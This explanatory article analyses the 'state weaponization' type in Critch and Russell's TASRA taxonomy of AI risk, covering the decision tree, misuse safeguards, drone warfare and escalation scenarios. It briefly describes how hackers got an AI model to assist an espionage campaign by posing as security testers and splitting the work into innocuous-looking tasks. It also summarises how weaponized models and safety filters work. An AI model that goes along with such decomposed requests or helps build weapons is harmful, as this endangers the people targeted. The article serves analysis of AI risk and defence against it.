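# State Weaponization of AI in Critch and Russell's TASRA Taxonomy

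## The TASRA paper and its six types of risk

*TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell posted to the preprint server arXiv on 12 June 2023, sets out six types of large-scale risk from artificial intelligence (AI). One of them, state weaponization, covers AI that people acting for a government body create to inflict harm in war, civil war or law enforcement. It comes last in the paper's sorting procedure, so it applies only to cases that fit none of the other five types.

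At the time, Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell, who founded the center, is a professor of computer science there and co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Their paper came out two weeks after the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction. In *TASRA*, the forum post announcing the paper, Critch (2023) described the paper as partly a reply to people who wanted more detail, and mentioned a recent Twitter exchange between the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio. He conceded that many of the ideas would be familiar to the forum's readers, but he hoped to persuade everyone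 else of the value of looking for risks with logically exhaustive arguments, which divide up all the possibilities and leave none out.

TASRA classifies societal-scale harm, which means harm to a whole society or sufficiently widespread harm to individuals and groups. This definition sets no exact threshold, and it covers extinction as well as much milder outcomes. In one of the paper's stories, a free chatbot keeps advising its users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, whole groups of friends quit their jobs or leave college together, and unemployment rises.

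### The five questions

Critch and Russell sort these harms with a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. A "yes" leads to the next question, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

1. Is there a unified group of creators? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In the paper's "production web" story, companies automate one after another until they trade mostly among themselves, and no single company is to blame when humans can no longer steer the result.
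2. Do the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". A social media company trains a program to write hate speech so that it can test its filters, and the output leaks onto the internet.
3. Do they expect a substantial risk of harm? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant for a billion users picks up the habit of making them nervous about each other, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions.
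4. Do they intend the harm? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference. A company has good reason to think that its product hurts people and carries on because the product is profitable.
5. Are they primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they are, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Suppose an army builds a system to find and kill enemy soldiers and uses it on a societal scale. The army is a unified group of creators, so this is not a case of diffuse responsibility. It expects the system to have a major impact and to hurt people, it intends that harm, and it is part of the state. The case therefore meets all five conditions for Type 6, state weaponization.

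The fourth question is whether harm is intended, regardless of whether it is justified. All five answers are therefore the same for an army that invades a country and for an army that defends it within the laws of war. Classifying a use of AI as "weaponization" in this scheme doesn't imply that the use was wrong.

### Why the tree has no gaps

Critch and Russell modeled their tree on fault tree analysis, a safety engineering technique that dates to a 1961 Bell Labs study of missile launch control. An engineer starts with the event that must not happen, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same of each cause until the branches cover every route to the event. Critch and Russell borrow the practice of working down from the bad outcome and covering every case. A full fault tree also joins its branches with logical "and" and "or" gates, so that an engineer who knows how often the parts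 fail can calculate how often the whole will. TASRA's tree has no gates or probabilities, so it classifies harms without estimating how likely they are.

The tree has five questions, each with two possible answers. For the first four, one answer ends the chain and the other leads to the next question, while both answers to the fifth end it. This gives six endpoints, and the tree covers every case because each must reach exactly one of them.

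This classification works only if its questions have answers. The second to the fifth ask what "the creators" expect and intend, but a loose group of firms, states and hobbyists may share no expectations or intentions. The first question separates out such cases before the others are asked. Critch and Russell therefore describe Type 1 as a hedge, covering cases that Types 2 to 6 might miss because no single institution was primarily responsible.

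The tree is therefore exhaustive, but two people using it might not always agree. "Unified", "major" and "substantial" are all matters of degree, and "unified" is especially important for weapons. An army seldom builds a system alone. It buys from a contractor, who may have started from a model that somebody else released to the public. If that chain of suppliers is not a unified group, the classification ends at the first question, before the question about the state is reached. The phrase "primarily responsible" helps here, since an army that orders and specifies a weapon is primarily responsible for it on any ordinary reading. It helps less where two armies' automated systems react to each other and start a war that neither government wanted. Each system has a clear creator but the war does not, so on a strict reading the harm belongs under diffusion of responsibility.

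An exhaustive taxonomy is also easy to make, and Critch and Russell warn that it can be useless. In their example, sorting harms by whether some number attached to them is prime gives every harm a place but teaches nobody anything. A good taxonomy has to reveal risks that people had overlooked or point to something they can do.

Their own choice is to sort by accountability, that is, by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. The answers bear on where to look for trouble and which policies have a chance of working, and the paper's recommendations do change from type to type:

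- For diffusion of responsibility, Critch and Russell want institutions that can watch the combined behavior of algorithms around the world, because an audit of one company at a time would miss it.
- For impacts bigger than expected, they look to professional standards and to systems that predict and limit their own effects.
- For impacts worse than expected, they turn to research on making AI serve the real interests of its users and of everyone else.
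- Willful indifference calls for outside audits, and for AI whose decisions an auditor can interpret.
- Against criminals they suggest program obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but outsiders cannot easily take it apart or alter it.

The tools for stopping criminals might also stop states that have no strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, Critch and Russell turn instead to scientists' refusal to build weapons and to AI that could help rivals reach agreements.

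### Earlier ways of sorting AI risks

Critch had used a similar tree in an earlier paper with Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). ARCHES dealt only with human extinction, and with AI that is both misaligned with human survival and "prepotent", which means roughly that its effects would transform the world and nobody could stop them. Critch and Krueger classified the ways such a system might come into use with a decision tree that they, too, called exhaustive. Its first question is also whether a single team was responsible. The next two are whether the team failed to see how powerful the system would be and whether it failed to see that the system was misaligned. These closely resemble TASRA's "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" types.

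The two trees differ after that. The 2020 version has a branch for systems that get out against their developers' wishes, for instance because soldiers or terrorists seize the code by force. TASRA has no separate type for this. The 2020 version then puts everything voluntary into one final category, for which Critch and Krueger give the examples of indifference, confusion and malice, such as that of "a military or terrorist organization". TASRA gives indifference its own type and puts military and terrorist organizations in two different types.

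An older taxonomy also puts military and criminal AI in the same category. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight categories, according to when and how they became dangerous. The timing is either before or after deployment, and the cause is either on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently, through changes the system makes to itself. The category for systems made dangerous on purpose before deployment includes robot soldiers, military drones, cyber weapons, and software written to commit crimes. Yampolskiy thought this category was the most important problem in AI safety and the hardest to defend against.

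Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's taxonomy non-exhaustive, and he did not claim otherwise. He set out to survey "a number of circumstances" and noted that most of the problems he listed would fit several cells. The more important difference between the two taxonomies is what their users must decide. Yampolskiy ended with the worry that somebody will have to distinguish a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon. TASRA does not require this distinction, because it classifies any weapon that a state builds to kill people as Type 6.

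By the time TASRA appeared, people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal, and added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. For example, if AI made it easier to track missile submarines, a government might fear for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and escalate early in a crisis, even without any malfunction or misuse.

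The fit with TASRA is rough. Accidents correspond to the two "than expected" types and misuse to the two kinds of weaponization. Structure comes closest to diffusion of responsibility, and Critch and Russell cite the article under that heading. Willful indifference falls between accident and misuse, since the creators foresee the harm but don't intend it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a good example, though it is far below societal scale. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected in time to brake. The engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad. TASRA's fourth question identifies this combination of known risk and no intent to harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead used the case to show how the market and a new chief executive put pressure on the engineers.

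That difference matters more for states than for car companies. They argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk about the same. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. Rival countries also have no higher authority that could impose a rule on both. In TASRA's tree, a weapon built because of such a rivalry is Type 6, and the state that built it is accountable. That seems right, but none of the five answers records the rivalry. Critch and Russell plainly know that it matters, since the remedies they propose for Type 6 target the incentives for war.

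### TASRA in later reviews

Later surveys mention *TASRA*, mostly in passing. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes it in its reference list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, names all six types and calls the scheme a taxonomy based on accountability. He also remarks that the way this literature covers and categorizes risks seems "fairly subjective". That criticism applies even to an exhaustive tree like *TASRA*'s, because someone has to choose the questions that sort the cases.

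The fullest treatment is in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 documents, and by 2026 they had reached 1,725 risks from 74. They used TASRA as one of four key papers to check that their literature search was finding what it should. However, they started their own classification of causes from Yampolskiy's grid, which they found simple, comprehensive and much cited. TASRA is not on their list of the twenty most cited documents as of November 2025, the last of which has 122 citations.

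Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, into 24 subdomains, and their tables mark TASRA as covering four of them: weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm; competitive dynamics; governance failure; and lack of capability or robustness. The median document covers eight. The tables code each document as a whole, so the place of Type 6 has to be inferred, but of the four only the weapons subdomain suits it. TASRA is not marked as covering the subdomain that includes surveillance. The weapons subdomain almost certainly includes criminal weaponization too, because its description cites TASRA for terrorism and the disruption of law enforcement. The classification by cause does not draw the fifth question's distinction between states and criminals either, because its categories for who causes a risk are "human", "AI" and "other", and both fall under "human".

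## How state weaponization differs from criminal weaponization

TASRA separates Type 5 (criminal weaponization) from Type 6 (state weaponization) with the last question in its decision tree, which asks whether the AI's creators are "primarily state actors, i.e., acting on behalf of a government body". For both types, the earlier answers establish that a unified group built the technology and meant it to harm someone.

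Type 5 covers more than the label "criminal" suggests. Critch and Russell describe it as criminal entities creating AI to inflict harm, for instance for terrorism or to fight law enforcement. But the question that leads to Type 5 isn't about crime, so the category includes everyone who intends harm and doesn't work for a government. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 AI incidents, gives some examples that are very different from terrorism, including apps for making fake nude images of real people and online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search results against competing sellers. How much of this is criminal depends on the country.

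### Keeping tools away from criminals

Critch and Russell wrote no story for Type 5, criminal weaponization, because they thought the danger was easy to imagine. Someone could use an algorithm that pilots delivery drones to carry explosives, or change the goal of a therapy program to causing trauma. In both examples, someone modifies an existing harmless product. The practical problem is how to release useful software that other people can't turn into a weapon.

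TASRA's worked example is a program, D, that takes a picture and returns a paragraph describing it. The developers want to release D to the public, but they don't want anyone to use it to target or study individuals, so it has to refuse pictures of people. One approach is to train a new version on data without such pictures and hope it describes them badly. Critch and Russell call this naive, because the new version might generalize well enough to describe people anyway, and retraining can be expensive.

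They prefer to leave D unchanged and train a second, simpler program, A, to judge whether a picture is acceptable. The combined program, SD, runs A first and passes the picture to D only if A returns "true". But a hacker could take SD apart and run D without the check, so the developers would release an obfuscated (scrambled) version, Ob(SD), whose two parts nobody can easily separate.

For the scrambling, Critch and Russell look to indistinguishability obfuscation. It formally guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts in its background section that this weaker guarantee remained after cryptographers proved that a more ambitious kind of obfuscation was impossible in general.

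Critch and Russell acknowledged that the technique was too inefficient to use and asked whether researchers could speed it up for neural networks and base it on safer assumptions. Cryptographers had already made progress on the assumptions by 2020. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed the theoretical result but warned that simple calculations would take days. Speed is still the obstacle. In *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) call the technique "far from practical", and the roadmap for *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make it practical, is 10% complete.

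The naive approach has worked better than Critch and Russell feared, at least for some kinds of knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter language models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

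Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot filtered out hacking data as well before publishing the new model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it. Filtering may be less effective against hacking than it is for biology, because hacking draws on ordinary programming, which a coding model has to learn anyway.

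Even perfect obfuscation would protect only the link between the check and the program, so people could still fool the check. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who got the company's Claude model to help them by posing as security testers and dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. A check like A, which judges one input at a time, could pass all of these tasks.

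### Why states have a type of their own

A government without a strong AI laboratory has to get a capable model from another developer, who can withhold it or release it with safeguards. As Critch and Russell point out, the tools for stopping criminals might therefore work on such a state too. A government with its own laboratory can train a model without safeguards. This is the practical reason for separating state from criminal weaponization, and why the remedies for Type 6 are so different.

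The reason for separating the two types is a difference in capability, but the fifth question sorts cases by whom the creators work for. A state with no laboratory therefore falls under Type 6 even if the Type 5 tools would stop it, while a rich company that meant to do harm would fall under Type 5 even though the tools would be useless against it.

Withholding a tool also works only if nobody else supplies a good enough substitute. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that foundation models, which users can adapt to many tasks, have made military AI easier for states with smaller economies to obtain. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors control, and warns that AI's rapid spread makes access harder to restrict. The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models probably matters more for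 states than for most criminals, because a state is more likely to have weapons scientists who can supply the missing information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that someone, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work on Claude but didn't stop the platform, because it ran on other models on local machines.

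Hoffmann's study suggests another reason to treat states separately, which is that societies accept some of the harm that states intend. Critch and Russell don't give this reason. A government can ban an AI system whose only purpose is unacceptable harm, but for armies and police, Hoffmann thinks the aim should be to limit harm to what is necessary, through rules on when they may rely on AI and independent bodies that can investigate violations.

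### Creators or deployers?

The tree's questions are about the technology's creators. But Critch and Russell describe Type 6 as AI "deployed by states in war, civil war, or law enforcement", and a state can deploy a weapon it did not help create. Their remark about states without strong laboratories also makes sense only if those states weaponize technology that others made.

Type 5 has the same problem. The engineers who wrote the delivery-drone software wanted to deliver parcels, not cause harm, so if the questions are about them, the case never reaches Type 5. It may well stop at Type 2, since Critch and Russell's examples of that type include "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype".

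The tree's five questions are therefore either all about whoever built the technology (the creator reading) or all about whoever put it to use (the deployer reading).

TASRA has a single question about intent, which allows only one answer. Hoffmann avoids this limit by separating "harm by design", where both the developer and the user intend harm, from "AI misuse", where only the user does. She makes the distinction because a remedy has to target the actor with the harmful intent. She admits that outsiders often can't tell whether someone misused an existing model or built one to cause harm. Slattery and colleagues record part of the same difference by noting whether a risk arises before or after deployment.

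### Five test cases

In many cases, the result depends on which reading is used. Critch and Russell don't work through the five cases below, so the results are based on an analysis of their wording and are not their own claims. Each case assumes societal-scale harm, which the real examples may not have reached.

| Case | Creator reading | Deployer reading |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds a weapon for a ministry | Type 6 | Type 6 |
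| A state-backed group uses a company's general model for espionage | Type 3 or 4 | Type 6 |
| A state's weapon reaches a militia | Type 6 | Type 5 |
| Police use a surveillance system whose builders expect net benefit | Usually Type 3 or 4 | Type 3, 4 or 6, depending on what the police expect and intend |
| A faction uses AI to seize the state | Type 5 if the faction built it, Type 6 if the army built it as a weapon | Type 5, unless the faction already acts for a government body |

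Private firms that work to a ministry's order are clearly covered by the phrase "acting on behalf of a government body". Classification is harder when the builders' link to the state is unclear. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a small team in Russia that used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones, which could select human targets without a person's approval. The team claimed to have money from the defense ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic couldn't verify this, and judged that the team was freelance and not a state entity. On the creator reading, the drones are Type 6 if the ministry commissioned them and Type 5 if it didn't, even if the same army ends up using them.

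Anthropic concluded in a 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to target about 30 organizations and had broken into a handful. If the taxonomy's questions are about the deployers, here the hackers, the attacks are Type 6 (state weaponization), assuming that theft of secrets counts as harm. If the questions are about the creator, Anthropic, the attacks were unintended. If the company saw no substantial risk in its model, they are Type 3 (worse than expected). But Anthropic knew that people could misuse its models, and it defended releasing them on the grounds that the same abilities help defenders. Taken literally, the questions then make the attacks Type 4 (willful indifference). This is an odd label for a company that had safeguards and banned the accounts, but none of the five questions is about what the creators did to prevent the harm.

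If a militia fires a weapon that an army built to kill people, the harm is still Type 6 on the creator reading. On the deployer reading it becomes Type 5, unless the militia is fighting on a government's behalf. Either classification leaves out an accountable party, since the army is accountable for making the weapon and perhaps for losing it, and the militia for the attack. It may also be unclear who counts as a government. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Rival authorities claim to govern that territory, so people could agree on who the creators are and still disagree on the answer to the fifth question.

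A police surveillance system is Type 3 if its builders see no substantial risk in it, and Type 4 if they see the risk and accept it. Applying the taxonomy's questions to the police who deploy it instead may not change the type, because they may also expect a net benefit. But the fourth question is whether the creators intend the AI to harm "anyone", and a system that helps to imprison people harms them, whether or not they deserve it. Read literally, that could make even ordinary policing Type 6, along with a system whose builders work for the police and want it to lead to arrests. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to wrongful arrests, and classifies these as failures of the AI because nobody intended the error.

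Rebels who build their own AI weapons belong in Type 5 (criminal weaponization). If the type depends on who deploys the weapon, they move to Type 6 (state weaponization) once they govern, even if they use the same machines against the same people. The two sides in a civil war can therefore get different types for identical weapons. A coup by army officers is harder to classify, because the officers are on the state's payroll but aren't acting on the government's behalf. Critch and Russell join "state actors" and "acting on behalf of a government body" with an "i.e.", which treats them as equivalent.

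One possible fix is to count whoever repurposes a system as the creator of the result. Someone who adapts a delivery drone to carry explosives, for example, has created a weapon. This fits both Critch and Russell's examples and the word "weaponization". It also moves the espionage case to Type 6, because the hackers built their own framework, which connected copies of Claude to standard hacking tools.

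Treating whoever repurposes a system as its creator doesn't help when a militia fires a weapon exactly as the army built it, or when police use a surveillance system as sold, because neither has repurposed anything. This approach also needs a rule for how much change is enough. Retraining a model would surely count, but it is less clear that typing a misleading request into one would. The approach also leaves out the original developer, who would have to build the safeguards proposed for Type 5. Going through the decision tree twice, once for the builder and once for the user, would include both, but a single harm could then have two types.

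### Sorting by where the intent lies

Two years after TASRA, Critch and Jacob Tsimerman took a different approach in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They classify only omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans. They divide intentional omnicides into four categories, by whether the intent to kill lay with states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Unintentional omnicide is the fifth category, and a scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one it fits.

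If a government means to kill enemy soldiers and the war then kills nearly all of humanity, Critch and Tsimerman count the omnicide as intentional, even if no one meant to kill everyone. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering the bystanders too.

This scheme removes the problem of creators and deployers because it doesn't depend on who built the AI. The intent would lie with the state if a state-backed group deliberately caused an omnicide with a company's model, and with the militia if a militia did so with a captured weapon. The scheme also separates institutions from individuals, whom TASRA groups together in Type 5. In the story about institutions, a robotics company releases a pathogen during a conflict with governments, while in the one about individuals, small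 groups rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds. The scheme also has a category for AI that forms its own intent to kill, whereas TASRA's question about intent covers only the creators.

The boundary around states is still not entirely clear. In the robotics story, governments also use military force against the companies. Because states come before institutions in the order, a strict reader might move the whole story into the state category. A faction halfway through seizing power is as hard to place here as in TASRA.

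The scheme is also much narrower. It covers only omnicide, so it excludes the police case and almost any war. It leaves out who built the AI, so it can't be used to determine whether a developer shares responsibility for what a state did with its model. Critch and Tsimerman also propose no remedies. They explain that any way of preventing omnicide gives somebody the power to prevent it, and that they considered who should hold that power too political a question for their paper.

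## War, surveillance and repression by states

TASRA has no numbered story about state weaponization. It has at least one for each of the four types in which nobody intends harm, but for states Critch and Russell wrote only a short sketch of how things could go wrong:

1. Some people argue that armies could ideally send drones to fight other drones, so that nations could find out who would win a war without anyone dying.
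2. Technically, this is not far from using drones to kill people in large numbers.
3. Such conflicts could escalate and cause violence and death on an unprecedented scale.
4. Populations that had been targets of mass killing would live in widespread fear and oppression.

Critch and Russell attribute the idea of casualty-free battles to others, and agree that such battles would be a major improvement on present-day war if states didn't escalate beyond them. They name no countries and don't explain what would cause escalation.

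### Battles without casualties

On 15 June 2023, three days after the paper appeared, Russell gave evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on lethal autonomous weapons, which can locate, select and attack human targets without human intervention. When a member asked about his phrase "sole ownership fallacy", Russell said it meant assuming that only one's own forces and their allies will have such weapons. People who assume this often point out that the weapons keep "our soldiers" out of harm's way. Russell replied that if the enemy has them too, our soldiers face the same danger we hoped to inflict on theirs.

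The argument for casualty-free battles is free of this mistake, because in it both sides have drones. Its weakness is that the losing side has to accept the result. Russell (2021), in *AI in warfare*, a lecture for the BBC, considered whether machines will do all the fighting or whether a side will surrender only when its real losses become unacceptable. A government that has lost its drones but none of its people has little reason to give in, unless it expects the winner's drones to attack people next. A battle between drones could therefore settle a war only if the winner could credibly threaten to kill people afterwards.

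Machines have taken over much of the fighting in Ukraine, but casualties remain high. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports a former Ukrainian defense minister's statement that drones make 95% of battlefield strikes. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October. That count comes from one side of the war, but even a tenth of it would be more than 30,000 casualties. Russell told the committee in 2023 that drones were probably raising casualties in Ukraine, because they dropped grenades into trenches and helped artillery find its targets.

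Drones do fight other drones in Ukraine. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, found that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia then turned to jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down a smaller share. Ukraine also downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*), any of which could have called in an attack on whatever it spotted. Ukraine destroys these drones to protect people and equipment on the ground, so drone combat is part of an ordinary war and doesn't replace it.

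### The cost and number of drones

Russell's main worry about autonomous weapons was how many of them one attacker could use. The supply of pilots limits the size of an attack with piloted drones, but he told the committee that a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could afford, in the tens of thousands or conceivably the millions. He imagined that each could cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and thought that a large enough attack would kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. Such weapons would also be more useful to attackers than nuclear ones, since they could select victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would leave no radioactive wasteland.

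He didn't expect the software to be much of an obstacle. A self-driving car needs "eight 9s" of reliability (99.999999%), he said, while a weapon typically has one (90%) at best. Armies had still moved slowly, partly because they feared breaking the laws of war with a machine that couldn't tell civilians from soldiers. That concern wouldn't slow a state that wants to kill civilians, which supports Critch and Russell's claim that the technology for mass killing is close.

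In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) doubted that states or terrorists could soon cause a catastrophe with drones, which they defined as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world within at most several years. They used the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, assuming that each drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed, and delivery doubles the cost. By comparison, they estimated that a US B61 nuclear bomb costs $4.9 million and a North Korean warhead $18 million to $53 million. Drones therefore looked like worse value than most existing weapons of mass destruction, although not dramatically so, and they might be easier to obtain. Maas and colleagues also cited a 2019 forecast that global purchases of attack drones would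 total about 2,000 over the next decade.

Drone production has since grown. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and it planned to make 7 million in 2026. Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV ("first-person view") drones in 2026, which pilots steer through a camera feed, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. Most of these drones are probably much smaller than the ones in the 2019 forecast, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But Maas and colleagues also said that a catastrophe could become possible if the whole consumer drone industry switched to weapons, and they expected that industry to sell 9.6 million drones in 2030. Ukraine and Russia together planned to make more than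 14 million in 2026.

The price has not fallen anywhere near £6. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reported that Ukraine had budgeted about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones and expected to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025. That is roughly $4,000 each, averaged over everything from small quadcopters to long-range aircraft. At that price, Aguirre's attack would cost $1.6 billion. Small killer drones would presumably be cheaper than the average, but Russell's landmine comparison is still a guess about future mass production.

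Aguirre's assumption that a drone can be as good as a bullet also looks doubtful given Ukraine's figures. If Ukraine made drones at the planned rate through October, it produced about 19 for every Russian casualty it counted, and casualties normally include the wounded. The ratio is crude, because many drones do reconnaissance or attack vehicles, and soldiers have trenches and jammers that people in a city don't, but it is far from Aguirre's two drones per casualty. The production limit that Maas and colleagues relied on has mostly gone, but it is still difficult to get a drone to its victim.

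They thought that AI combined with nuclear weapons was the greater danger, and outlined six scenarios in which using AI in, around or against nuclear forces makes escalation more likely. This is persuasive because the means of killing millions already exist, and AI would only have to make their use more likely. Drones still belong in Type 6, however, because TASRA's threshold for societal-scale harm is much lower than a million deaths, and the war in Ukraine would pass it on any reasonable reading.

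Russell also expected armed groups to get these weapons, and noted that about 100 million AK-47 rifles are in non-government hands. But he thought that a group like Islamic State could not secretly run a factory making millions of drones. It could convert civilian drones, but at that smaller scale human pilots would do better than software. The danger from armed groups therefore depends on states, whose factories would have to fill the arms markets first. For this reason, and because he considered the spread of the software inevitable, he wanted to ban the physical weapons. The group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software fits his expectation that the software would spread.

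### How much of this is AI?

TASRA covers harm from AI, but a drone with a human pilot may use very little AI. Totals for drone production and casualties are therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Better evidence is hard to get because an observer on the ground usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkey's Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya autonomously. When Russell raised the drone's abilities at a meeting in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador called the story slander and denied that the weapon had ever been autonomous. Russell had brought archived copies of the original advertisements, which promised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition.

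For 2026, the clearest account of who built such a weapon and what it does is Anthropic's report on a small Russian team that used Claude to program a swarm of attack drones. The report is direct evidence that people are building what Russell described, though on the scale of one team rather than an army.

Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, argued that Russell's picture was one-sided. He expected Western armies to use AI mainly for supplies and to help commanders make decisions, and had seen no sign that the British officers he talked to wanted lethal autonomous weapons. Western interest in combat drones has grown considerably since then. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a US plan to put the military's scattered drone programs under a single headquarters by 1 October 2027. The command's mission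 is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Congress must authorize the command, although the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law. "Unmanned" includes drones with remote pilots, so the plan is better evidence for Russell's prediction about numbers than for machines that choose whom to kill.

### How a drone war might escalate

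Critch and Tsimerman filled in the missing mechanism two years later, in a story about how states could kill almost everyone:

1. Robots and cheap solar power let countries supply themselves. They trade less, come to see each other as expendable, and prepare for war.
2. Governments promote drone-on-drone warfare because it saves lives and money. Millions of drones guard disputed borders, and AI takes over from human operators because only AI can coordinate so many.
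3. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their "red lines" and coding them directly into the drones, which attack by themselves when the other side crosses one.
4. The drones overreact. Each counterattack crosses a deeper line and sets off a larger one, until a global war kills almost all humans.

The story begins with governments promoting the casualty-free battle from the TASRA sketch. Self-sufficiency removes a reason for peace, but the same cascade could occur between two heavily armed trading partners.

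The exchange escalates only if each side overreacts. Critch and Tsimerman use no mathematics, but a simple model can illustrate this. Suppose each counterattack is *r* times as large as the attack before it. If *r* is 0.5, the exchange dies out, and the attacks add up to twice the first one. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth counterattack is almost 58 times as large as the original attack. A false alarm could also start the exchange. Russell told the Lords that an enemy could print a pattern on a lamppost that makes a weapon's software identify it as a tank, and the same trick might make a border drone falsely detect an invasion.

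The most important step in the story is the failure of every government to stop the exchange as it grows. In the "flash crash" of 2010, another of Critch and Russell's examples, trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, and humans then reversed the damage. Nobody can reverse deaths, but leaders could still call off the drones. Critch and Tsimerman say they don't because it is practically difficult and looks weak to voters. Fear of looking weak might well keep a leader fighting after the loss of a border post, but that is much harder to believe once most of the voters are dying. The story therefore depends on machines that their owners can't recall, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why any military would build them that way.

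Nuclear weapons would make the story more plausible, because the exchange would need to escalate for only a few rounds before it turned nuclear. Leaders would have much less time to intervene, and killing most of humanity would not require tens of millions of drones.

### Is automatic retaliation deliberate?

A government that programs drones to kill intruders intends to harm them, even if it hopes no intruder ever comes, so the answer to TASRA's question about intent is yes. Critch and Tsimerman also count their story as intentional, by analogy with transferred intent in murder cases.

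The analogy is imperfect because the murderer does all the killing, whereas in the cascade each government's drones respond to another's. A strict reader of TASRA could therefore classify the whole war as diffusion of responsibility. If the designers expected a measured response and got a massive one, the excess looks more like the "worse than expected" type.

When Russell gave evidence to the committee, a member asked him about a drone strike on a wedding in Afghanistan. Russell assumed that the commander had made a mistake in good faith. He said that launching a weapon known to be bad at telling civilians from soldiers would be different, because that is a deliberate decision to use an indiscriminate weapon. By the same reasoning, officials who hand retaliation to software that they know overreacts are responsible for the overreaction, because they made a deliberate decision when they coded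 the red line, perhaps years before the war.

### Surveillance and repression

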